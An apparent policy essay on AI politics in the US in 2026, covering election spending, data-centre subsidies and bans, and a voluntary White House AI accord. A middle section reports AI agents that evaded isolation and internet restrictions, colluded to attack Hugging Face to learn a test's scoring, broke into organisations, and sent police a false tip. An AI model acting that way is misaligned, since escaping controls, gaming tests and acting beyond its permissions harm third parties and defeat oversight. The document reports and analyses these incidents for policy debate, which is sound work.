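AI was still an important issue. Two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that 56% called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. Many were probably thinking of jobs and electricity bills, but Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia, raised extinction risk in his victory speech. He said that technology billionaires "build bunkers" while they warn that their own AI could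 wipe out humanity.

### Does the money change votes or frighten politicians?

Campaigns find it very hard to persuade people in a general election, because most voters already know which party they prefer. In 2018, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on general-election votes. Most of the experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, so they are weaker evidence about television. Kalla and Broockman did find some persuasion in primaries, where party labels don't help voters choose, so it made sense for Leading the Future to concentrate on primaries.

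A super PAC can also influence politicians without swaying any voters. In a 2013 paper, the economists Marcos Chamon and Ethan Kaplan modelled an interest group that threatens to fund a politician's opponent. If the politician gives in, the group doesn't have to spend the money, so spending records understate its influence. As in Lindblom's argument about investment, a politician may drop a bill before anyone complains.

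Donations can also buy access. In an earlier experiment, Kalla and Broockman had a political group ask 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior officials were at least three times as likely to attend when the group said the attendees were donors rather than just constituents. The experiment did not test whether the meetings affected votes or policy.

Signs that AI money has frightened politicians are hard to find, partly because those who stay quiet out of fear leave no record. Politicians who did speak up became bolder after the midterms. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Joe Biden, expects members to fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI spending.

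Crypto's experience points the same way. In September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 against advancing a major bill the industry wanted, even though crypto groups had already spent over $200 million on that year's elections, according to Truthout's *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*. Brown's victory then made the threat behind that spending less convincing.

Leading the Future may still find it easier to block laws than to pass them. Its spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. This requirement helps the companies defeat federal safety rules, but it also makes it hard to pass a federal law pre-empting state AI laws. In 2025, Republicans tried to avoid the 60-vote requirement by using a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority.

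### Why a rich industry lost 99 to 1

Leading the Future's fundraising cannot explain the moratorium or its defeat, because the super PAC was founded after the Senate vote. Stargate and many other large investment pledges came before the vote, but the moratorium still failed. More pledges followed before the December order. By then Trump was openly arguing that state laws threatened investment, although he had promised to deregulate AI long before.

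His message in November and the order in December are the strongest recorded evidence that a wish for investment shaped US AI policy. Neither document discusses whether state laws might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. That omission is more consistent with officials never weighing the risk than with their knowingly accepting it.

The federal government threatened to withhold broadband funds from states that regulated AI, which is partly why several Republican senators disliked the moratorium. No company is known to have set a similar condition on its investments, either by promising to invest if Washington overrode state laws or by threatening to withdraw an investment if it did not.

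Republican governors are the most useful comparison because they belong to Trump's party and also want data centres and jobs, but most of them opposed the moratorium. A politician can evidently want investment without giving AI companies everything they ask for. However, governors have their own reason to protect state powers, and the laws they defended mostly concerned children, artists and fraud. When Utah considered a frontier AI bill, its Republican senate let it die after one letter from the White House.

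Structural power also did little to help the industry in this fight. A company that dislikes one state's rules can threaten to build in another, but that worries that state's governor more than it worries a senator from a different state. Public attention had removed the advantage that Culpepper says business has on quiet, technical questions. The industry was also asking Congress to take an unpopular step, whereas in most of the other cases it only needed a government to do nothing. Losing the vote still left the companies free to build more powerful systems, because Congress has not passed a binding safety law for frontier developers.

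## Local opposition to data centres

For years, competition for data centres gave investors great power over American states and towns, because a builder that disliked one place could go to the next. Most states offered tax exemptions to attract data centres. But in 2026 towns banned new ones and states withdrew subsidies. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who a year earlier had called his state the "epicenter of AI development", ordered a pause, but voters still removed him.

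### What a locality gains and pays

A data centre can bring hundreds of construction jobs, but it needs few people to run it. The permanent jobs are often in security, maintenance or administration, and many of the workers work for local contractors instead of a large technology company, according to Spotlight PA (2026).

Property tax is often a bigger attraction. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) describes a typical three-building complex near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion. Local governments would waive $5.9 million of its $33.6 million property tax bill and collect the remaining $27.7 million.

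In return, the locality gives up land and often a lot of water and electricity. One megawatt can supply about 250 Texas homes at peak demand, so the 1.2-gigawatt Stargate campus in Abilene will need as much power as about 300,000 homes. If the grid needs new lines or power stations, other customers may have to pay for part of them.

Abilene also shows how uncertain the benefits are. Oracle representatives say the finished campus, worth roughly $33–60 billion, will provide 1,000 long-term jobs and pay the city about $30 million a year even after a tax abatement. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) cites a newspaper's estimate that the campus needs only about 100 people. The city's sales tax revenue through May was up 34% on the previous year, but rents have risen by nearly 50%.

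Texas also exempts data-centre equipment from its 6.25% state sales tax. If $20 billion of the equipment in Abilene qualified, the state would forgo $1.25 billion, or $1.25 million for each of Oracle's 1,000 jobs. If there are only 100 jobs, the figure rises to $12.5 million each. The $20 billion is an assumption, but chips and servers usually make up most of the cost of an AI data centre.

### How states competed

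Forty US states subsidise data centres, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). The most common subsidy is a sales tax exemption, which is especially valuable to AI companies because they replace expensive chips every few years.

Georgia's tax exemption for data centres cost the state $474.2 million in the 2025 fiscal year. University of Georgia researchers estimated that 70% of the state's data centres would exist without it. The other 30% produced $41.5 million in state tax revenue and added about $1.3 billion to the state's economy. The exemption may therefore have helped Georgians even though it hurt the state budget.

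Washington's legislative auditors found that companies had used a smaller tax exemption for three urban counties only to refurbish existing data centres, not to build new ones (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026, *2026 tax preference review*). They recommended letting the exemption expire.

| Exemption | Tax forgone | Jobs counted | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Georgia, 2025, all jobs | $432.7m after new revenue | 10,146 | $42,646 |
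| Georgia, 2025, operations jobs only | $432.7m after new revenue | 1,641 | $264,000 |
| Washington, 2023–26 | $42.4m | 53 | $800,000 |
| Abilene illustration, Oracle's job count | $1.25bn | 1,000 | $1.25m |
| Abilene illustration, lower job count | $1.25bn | About 100 | $12.5m |

Georgia's official cost of $42,646 per job looks low because most of the jobs are in construction and will end. The figure also depends heavily on how many data centres the exemption attracted. In 2022 the same university credited the exemption with 90% of the state's data-centre activity, according to the Washington Examiner's *30% of Georgia’s data centers traced to 2018 tax break*. At that rate, each job would cost about $11,500. The researchers said their earlier study had lacked some of the necessary data.

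If the newer estimate is right, Georgia gave up most of this money to attract data centres that would have come anyway. But no state could be sure that data centres would come without an exemption while its neighbours offered one, and each new exemption made it harder for other states to refuse.

States also badly underestimated the cost. In 2023, Texas expected to forgo about $130 million in 2025, but it later raised its estimate to over $1 billion, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). Axios' *Watchdog* (2025) reported that Virginia's data-centre exemptions cost $2.7 billion over ten years, 53% of the state's spending on business incentives. At least 14 states don't disclose their losses. Illinois stopped publishing its annual figure in 2023, even as the number of exempt projects rose from six in 2020 to 27 by 2024, Fortune (2026) reported.

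The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies Not Subsidies* (2026) argues that these exemptions are not really subsidies, because states usually exempt business equipment from sales tax. The economic case for doing so is good, since a tax on equipment gets passed on to customers, who may already pay sales tax on the final product. But that case applies to business equipment in general, whether or not it creates jobs, while politicians usually defended the exemptions by saying that data centres would create jobs.

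### From subsidies to bans

Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data centre projects worth about $130 billion between January and March 2026, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). That was about as much disruption as in the whole of 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833 in the same three months.

The $130 billion overstates the industry's loss, because a delayed project may still go ahead and some proposals were never likely to be built. Washington Examiner's *War on data centers a front in vital fight for AI* (2026) gives a lower figure of $85 billion for the value of cancelled projects. The column, which is hostile to the opposition, also cites a Brookings Institution count of more than 100 local moratoria by May. In July New York became the first state to impose a full moratorium. In September the board of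 Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres, voted to pause new applications.

Legislators moved more slowly on subsidies. At least 25 states considered bills to restrict or repeal them in 2026, but only eight passed one, and only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their states' subsidies. In Virginia, a dispute over the tax exemption for data centres, by then worth $1.6 billion a year, kept the legislature from passing a budget in its regular session.

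#### Electricity bills and the midterms

Electricity prices had risen by roughly 10% since early 2024, and Goldman Sachs analysts expected demand from data centres to keep pushing them up faster than inflation. Democrats who promised to pause or restrict data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans in November, according to Scripps News' *Voters elected governors to curb data centers* (2026). Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported that voters also sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, 21 of them in Ohio.

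The local measures are better evidence of voters' views on data centres than the governors' races, because people voted on data centres directly. Petrol prices were at a record high for an election day and many voters wanted to punish Trump, which could also have affected the governors' races. Adam Kovacevich, who leads a technology policy group, called attempts to make the election about data centres "wish-casting". CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed having a new data centre in their area but voted for Republican candidates anyway.

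### The Texas pause

Texas had more to lose than most states because it had about 27% of America's planned data-centre capacity. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to audit data centres seeking to join the grid and to approve no more connections until the audit was finished. In his letter, quoted in Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026), he put affordable power and water first but said the state must also keep creating jobs and attracting investment.

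The order covered much less than Abbott claimed. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) explains that ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, could not apply the order to many projects.

| Project | Effect of the August order |
|---|---|
| Over 75 megawatts and needing the ERCOT grid (about 300 projects) | No connection until the audit ends |
| 25–75 megawatts (over 150 projects) | A survey about power, water and effects on neighbours |
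| Under 25 megawatts | None |
| Own power plant and no grid connection | None |
| Outside the ERCOT grid | Unclear |

Even for the largest projects, ERCOT had already planned to check which were ready to build. It still expected to finish its main study of grid capacity in April 2027. ERCOT also promised to keep each company's survey answers confidential, and companies faced no clear penalty for refusing to answer. The state's agriculture commissioner, a Republican, called the order "all hat and no cattle".

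On 21 September Abbott went further and told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. He also promised to end their financial incentives in the next legislative session, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. Campaigners then found that the agency's automated system was still approving some construction permits, and the agency shut the system down.

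Abbott had begun the year with $105 million for his campaign, while his Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, had $3–4 million (Radcliffe, 2026, *Gina Hinojosa beats Greg Abbott, delivering Democrats' Texas dream*). She beat him by 57% to 41% in unofficial results. Trump blamed the defeat on Abbott's turn away from Republican policies in his last six months. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager, thought Abbott might have done better if he had restricted data centres earlier, but doubted that he would have won.

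Ten days after the election, Abbott's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished collecting information about effects on communities. The agency resumed issuing permits by 16 November, although the audit's findings were not due until 10 December. One of the first permits went to SpaceX for a $24 billion project. The pause on grid connections had not publicly ended by 28 November, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

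The audit's early results suggest that many of the projects behind the Texas boom were unlikely to be built. Companies had asked for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from its first study and provisionally put only 204, totalling 66 gigawatts, in the top tier. Officials who counted every request as likely investment would have greatly overestimated how much investment a pause could cost.

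Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium until the legislature passes stronger protections. Her decision whether to turn away projects that have funding and customers will be a much better test of investors' power than Abbott's pause was.

### How Washington and the companies responded

In July 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders wrote that the Trump administration was willing to override state objections and use federal land for data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium.

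Companies tried to reassure residents, but also to build despite their opposition. Google and Meta promised to limit their effects on nearby communities, although Texas had no clear way to enforce those promises. Chevron planned a gas plant solely for a Microsoft data centre, which would keep the project off the grid and therefore outside the scope of Abbott's August order. In Saline Township, Michigan, a town of 3,000, officials voted against a Stargate site, but the developers sued and reached a settlement that let them build it.

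### Why voters could defeat investment

Companies have structural power over officials because they can threaten to build elsewhere, but this works only while officials want the investment. The threat doesn't sway residents who oppose having a data centre nearby, and local officials stopped wanting the investment once they thought they would lose their jobs over it. The companies had offered more money than ever, so a fall in investment can't explain the change.

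Olson's account of why the public loses to industry also suggests why local opponents of data centres have an advantage. People who live near a site may face higher bills, noise and pressure on their water supply, which gives them good reason to attend meetings and organise. The benefits of one more data centre go mainly to the company and its users around the world, few of whom will turn up to argue for it. Residents can also ask their county board to refuse permission, which it has the power to do.

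Extinction risk is harder for voters to oppose than a local data centre, because it doesn't add to their monthly bills and they can't easily trace it to a particular building. A county that bans a data centre protects its own water, but if the company builds in the next county, the risk of extinction stays the same.

A large enough slowdown in construction could still limit the chips available for training frontier AI. There is little sign of such a slowdown so far. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* thought projects might move to other states, and the four largest spenders still planned to invest at least $720 billion in 2026.

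### Does the opposition distract from company power?

Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* that the opposition is legitimate but may suit AI companies, because it draws public attention away from the companies' wealth and political influence. The companies want to capture the value of whole industries, such as software and legal services, and can tolerate losing some building sites. Schneier and Sanders want people to push for state regulation, taxes on AI computing, limits on corporate money in politics and publicly controlled AI.

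They are right that opponents have had the most success against early, speculative proposals, and Saline Township shows how a well-funded developer can get around a local vote. But they offer no evidence that companies welcome the fight, and investors clearly didn't, since shares in companies building AI data centres fell as the election results came in.

The Texas governor's race also counts against the distraction argument. Hinojosa used data centres to attack Abbott's donors and told voters that "15 billionaire tech dudes" were increasingly controlling their land and lives, according to Mother Jones' *Gina Hinojosa wins Texas governor's race in political earthquake* (2026). She campaigned on the companies' political power, as Schneier and Sanders had wanted, with data centres as a concrete example.

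The fight over data centres evidently didn't prevent New York or Illinois from regulating frontier AI. New York has both a data centre moratorium and the RAISE Act, while Illinois paused its data centre subsidies and passed the strictest AI audit rules of any state. This is some evidence that data centres don't crowd out other AI issues, although both states have Democratic governments that might have acted on both issues anyway.

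Schneier and Sanders also regard the companies' arguments about catastrophic AI risk as mostly marketing. Some safety campaigners, by contrast, see opposition to data centres as an opportunity. An essay in The Guardian (2026) presented blocking data centres as a way to win AI safety rules. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for such rules, called Hinojosa's victory "truly earth-shaking". Steinhauser, who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres represented voters' fears about jobs, livelihoods and energy prices, but did not mention extinction.

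That difference could divide the alliance once companies start to compromise. Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, would allow new data centres if companies cover all their utility costs, use union labour and build on old industrial land. A company could meet all three conditions and still train a dangerous model at the site.

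## The White House accord of September 2026

Before the summer of 2026, officials could justify leaving AI companies alone by saying that the danger was speculative and that most of the companies opposed strict rules. Both arguments became much weaker within a few months, as AI agents broke into real organisations and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for slower development. President Trump still refused to regulate. Instead, on 29 September he and six technology executives signed a voluntary accord under which the companies arrange their own checks.

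### The break-in and the calls to slow down

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main aim was to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests.

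These incidents came nowhere near causing extinction, but they gave politicians victims and dates to discuss as well as forecasts. AI company employees raised the question of how fast AI should be developed in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

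On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed three steps:

- Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them.
- The industry would coordinate the pace of progress.
- Countries would cooperate.

Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay and made the same promise, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

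OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August. On 20 September one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access during training, and the company then paused training its most capable models. AI companies briefed Congress, and on 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council.

Amodei wanted to control the pace of AI development. He did not ask for a ban, and he still thought that halting development was a bad idea. Trump could have given him much of what he asked for without stopping the industry.

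### How Trump answered

Trump first replied that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country had. He also warned voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", a term he uses for both AI and data centres, according to the Los Angeles Times.

In the fable, a farmer kills the goose that lays golden eggs and loses the eggs. The story resembles Lindblom's argument that governments avoid rules because they fear losing the wealth that business produces. But Trump was talking to voters a few weeks before the midterm elections, so the phrase may be better evidence of what he thought would persuade them than of why he rejected regulation.

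He also argued that a slowdown could help Chinese companies and that federal law enforcement could deal with people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). The second argument doesn't fit the Hugging Face case, because the agents attacked without anyone telling them to.

On the day of the signing, Trump promised "unbelievable growth" (NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He told reporters that communities should oppose data centres only if they wanted to "end up being backwards and poor" (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact*, 2026). When asked why the rules were not tougher, he said the chief executives "love" America (The Free Press Journal's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). One of those executives, Amodei, told reporters the same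 day that the technology had "very real risks".

Trump seems to have thought that the danger of extinction was manageable, at least with him in charge. He never said that the risk was worth accepting, so he does not quite match the official in Russell's satire, who accepts a 25% risk of killing everyone.

### What the companies signed

The accord is 308 words long. Trump signed it with Zuckerberg, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Lisa Su of AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

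The text, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes at length, contains four main promises.

| Promise | What the company agrees to do | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems | Which controls count as "robust" |
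| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How independent the team is from the managers it checks |
| Outside assessment | Hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check the controls | Who qualifies, how they test and whether anyone publishes the results |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and make sure that staff fix any problems | What the directors must do about a serious problem |

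The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise the companies. Suppose an auditor finds that a model keeps trying to get around its restrictions. The auditor would report this to the board committee, which should make sure the company fixes it. But the company could decide a week of extra training was enough, release the model and tell nobody outside.

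One strength of the first promise is that it covers models in training. The Hugging Face break-in happened before OpenAI's model went on sale, and some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not apply at that stage.

However, the companies accepted no limit on how capable their models may become or how fast they may build them. Neither extinction nor the pace of development, which is Amodei's main concern, appears in the four promises. NEPM reports that companies were already doing or had already committed to some of what they promised.

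### Who wrote it

Zuckerberg drafted the accord, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). A few days before the signing, he sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and they discussed concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles that all the big companies could accept, and sent the other executives a draft. Huang helped get their support (NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact*, 2026). The story comes from *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), which cites an anonymous source.

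If this is right, the chief executive who saw no need for a general slowdown wrote the industry's response to the calls for one, with help from a man whose company sells chips to most of the other companies. Zuckerberg described the result as something "the whole industry could come to", but a text that every company can accept is unlikely to require much of the least willing one.

This is a clear example of instrumental power, but Zuckerberg probably didn't change Trump's mind. Trump had already rejected new guardrails, and the draft gave him a way to respond to public concern without imposing any.

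#### The antitrust problem

Companies that wanted to slow down together also risked breaking US antitrust law, which generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, regulators or customers could sue them, even if the purpose was safety. The companies therefore wanted an exemption.

A voluntary accord can't change antitrust law, which Congress passed. The accord lets the companies meet to discuss safety standards, as competitors in many industries do, but an agreement on the pace of development would still be legally risky. So the government declined to force the companies to slow down and also left in place a law that makes it harder for them to slow down together by choice.

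The day after the signing, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over the dangers their technology may pose to consumers. Axios reported that the inquiry had been under way for weeks, so it was not a response to the accord. Parts of the government were therefore willing to pressure the industry, but an investigation into consumer harm may have little effect on how companies train their most powerful models.

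#### The dialogue with China

On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to share information about AI incidents. China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, a prompt warning through an incident channel could make Beijing less likely to mistake the accident for an act of war. But neither government announced a limit on what its companies may build.

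The dialogue also weakens Trump's argument that competition with China rules out restraint. If both countries slowed down together, China would gain much less of the advantage he feared giving it, and he had just spent several days with Xi, the only person who could agree to a joint slowdown on China's behalf. But such an agreement would be very hard to verify, and Xi might well have refused.

### The Super Intelligence Force

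On the day of the signing, Trump also told government agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". This blurs the term's usual meaning and makes the debate about extinction harder to follow, because in official language a proposal to ban superintelligence now sounds like a proposal to ban every chatbot.

On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose is to keep the US ahead in AI and protect Americans' interests. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would make it easier to deal with the dangers.

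This argument is reasonable for a danger such as Chinese cyberattacks, since a country with better AI can build better defences. It works less well for loss of control, because if a company can't control its own model, being ahead of China only means that the accident happens in America first.

Clayton is a corporate lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and later the investment company Apollo, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* describes the other three leaders:

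- **Andrew Ferguson** chairs the FTC, so he is investigating the AI companies while helping to run a task force that is meant to keep them in the lead.
- **Emil Michael**, a defence official, was formerly chief business officer of Uber.
- **Scott Kupor**, who runs the government's personnel office, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, one of the main backers of the super PAC Leading the Future.

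Their backgrounds could make them sympathetic to investors but don't prove capture. Trump chose people who shared his views, and would probably have done so whatever the industry wanted.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science and technology advisers for a report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The third area could include whether people can keep control of advanced AI. But the head of Andreessen Horowitz is one of Trump's science and technology advisers, so people with large investments in AI may help judge its risks.

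The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael was to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other failures.

#### "Not optional"

In October, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, and that one of its test models had submitted visa applications. The task force replied that notifying the government and repairing the damage were "not optional".

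VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, call this a striking claim of federal power so soon after Trump had endorsed a voluntary system. The accord does not require companies to report incidents to the government. But Anthropic had good reason to take the demand seriously, because the Commerce Department had restricted two of its models in June.

The administration was therefore less passive than the accord suggests. It wanted to know about dangerous incidents and was willing to threaten companies over them. But it preferred to make demands case by case, which suits a president who thinks his own judgement is the best guardrail.

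The Justice Department announced a separate AI task force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate cases against foreign governments, criminals and companies that misuse AI. It also takes over the work of the group that Trump created to challenge state AI laws. Under the founding memo, officials must advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

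#### A self-governing industry

Clayton may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Clayton knows the model from Wall Street, where FINRA, a private body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them.

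FINRA has power because federal law requires most brokers to join, whereas an AI company could leave a voluntary body as soon as it disliked a decision. VandeHei and Allen reported that by late October the companies were working on different versions of self-regulation.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies and set the first dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

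| Deadline | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

These deadlines make the accord more concrete, though companies that miss them face no stated penalty. They are also long by the industry's standards. David Robinson, who recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, said the time between model generations is "measured in weeks", according to an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. A company could release several new models before its board committee first meets. By early December, neither Congress nor Trump had turned the accord's promises into law.

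### Can the companies police themselves?

Writing for the Brookings Institution, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler (2026) criticises the accord in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* for leaving companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. This freedom is the accord's most serious weakness, because a company that does not want to know whether its model can deceive its supervisors could hire an excellent auditor and not ask for that test.

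Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, compares the accord with the voluntary commitments that companies made under President Biden, which included specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Biden later issued an order that legally required companies to report their test results. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, adds that companies may put pressure on evaluators they employ or hire. The METR employee who spoke to California's legislators had the same concern.

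The best defence of the accord is the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. The libertarian think tank argues that rules set in advance may be too prescriptive and harm innovation, whereas a voluntary commitment lets companies and the government adapt as AI changes. Outside audits may also find faults before anyone gets hurt. If something does go wrong, the reports could help a court tell recklessness from an honest mistake.

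Cato also thinks the government may be able to enforce the promises. Federal law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, so the FTC might sue a company that publicly promises audits and doesn't carry them out. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to have "robust" controls, because the accord doesn't define the word.

Even Cato sees gaps in the accord. A new company that never signed would have promised nothing. The signatories don't know whether a good audit would protect them from punishment, or whether officials might cut off their sales abroad anyway. Cato worries that this uncertainty gives the president too much freedom to punish companies he dislikes. A clear law could be better for both the companies and the public.

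The four promises resemble the way large companies check their accounts, with internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. But the accord includes neither the public standards that financial auditors follow nor a regulator like the one that has inspected their work since the Enron scandal. Illinois's new law goes further than the accord because it will let the attorney general see the full audit reports.

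### Why would a company ask to slow down?

The Los Angeles Times reports that some critics thought Amodei and Altman were trying to please investors before selling shares to the public. They also suspected that the two men were preparing for the midterms, since many voters opposed data centres. A chief executive who promises outside evaluators may seem safer to invest with, and a warning that a product could be dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

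But there are reasons to doubt this suspicion. A company that slows down gives up revenue, and investors usually pay for growth. Amodei also delayed training Anthropic's next model after the company had already raised money in its November share sale. He would have had no obvious reason to do that if he had only wanted to sell shares.

A company leading the race might also want everyone to slow down because that would preserve its lead. This would explain why Amodei wanted coordination across the industry, but a sincere person would also want it because, as Russell says, investors might punish any company that slowed down alone.

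OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. It paused training after its own agents escaped its controls, so it was partly dealing with a problem it had caused. Altman agreed that the industry should control its pace, while Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, was funding a super PAC that wanted light national rules. A president who wanted to believe that OpenAI opposed strict regulation could easily find evidence of that.

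#### Offering the public a share

Several AI leaders also offered to spread the industry's wealth, according to VandeHei and Allen.

| Who | Offer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5% of its shares for a new public benefit fund | $100bn if the company were worth $2tn |
| Musk | One SpaceX share for every American child | $10.5bn |
| Altman | 5% of OpenAI for a US government fund | Preliminary; probably needs approval from Congress |

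Altman's idea would matter most for regulation. If the government owned 5% of OpenAI, a rule that halved the company's value would also halve the value of the government's stake. Ministers and officials normally depend on AI investment indirectly, through jobs, taxes and share prices, and a stake would make that dependence direct. Musk's gift could have a similar but weaker effect, since parents might dislike a law that reduced the value of their children's shares. There is no evidence that either man made his offer for this reason. People who expect AI to take many jobs also have a good argument for sharing its profits.

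### Lobbying, the boom or the president

Simple obedience to lobbying can't explain Trump's decision, because OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted mandatory national safety rules and didn't get them. Their support wasn't enough in Washington, although support from at least one leading developer had helped frontier safety laws pass in the states.

Disagreement among the companies helps explain this. Trump could listen to Zuckerberg and Huang, who wanted what he already wanted, and ignore Amodei. Huang was also one of his AI advisers. Anthropic had roots in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI, and VandeHei and Allen note that Trump's administration deeply distrusts the movement. Lobbying therefore probably influenced the form of the accord more than it influenced the decision not to regulate.

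The government's dependence on the AI boom is a better explanation than obedience to the companies, and it doesn't require the companies to agree. As Lindblom's theory would predict, a government may fear a slowdown even when some chief executives ask for one, because share prices could fall and data-centre builders could cancel projects whatever Amodei said. Trump's warning about the golden goose fits this explanation well, as does his habit of praising growth and data centres whenever reporters ask about safety.

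The timing fits Trump's own views better. In 2023, before any of the big investment pledges, he promised to cancel Biden's AI order, and he opposed new rules both before and after the summer's break-ins. No known pledge immediately preceded the accord. The new information was about the danger, and it led him to accept voluntary audits and demand incident reports, but not to limit development. A government carefully weighing risk against growth should have responded more strongly, because in Jones's model a small increase in the yearly risk can completely change the answer. But the break-ins were evidence about control, and Trump may not have thought they made extinction more likely.

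Trump's public reasons include both growth and rivalry with China. Rivalry is the less convincing reason, because he was also allowing Nvidia to sell powerful chips to Chinese companies, though he may sincerely want to win the race and be inconsistent about it. Nobody has reported that a company offered to invest in exchange for a voluntary accord, or threatened to cancel a project if Trump chose a law. But he and Johnson did discuss both safety and data-centre expansion with the executives at the same meeting.

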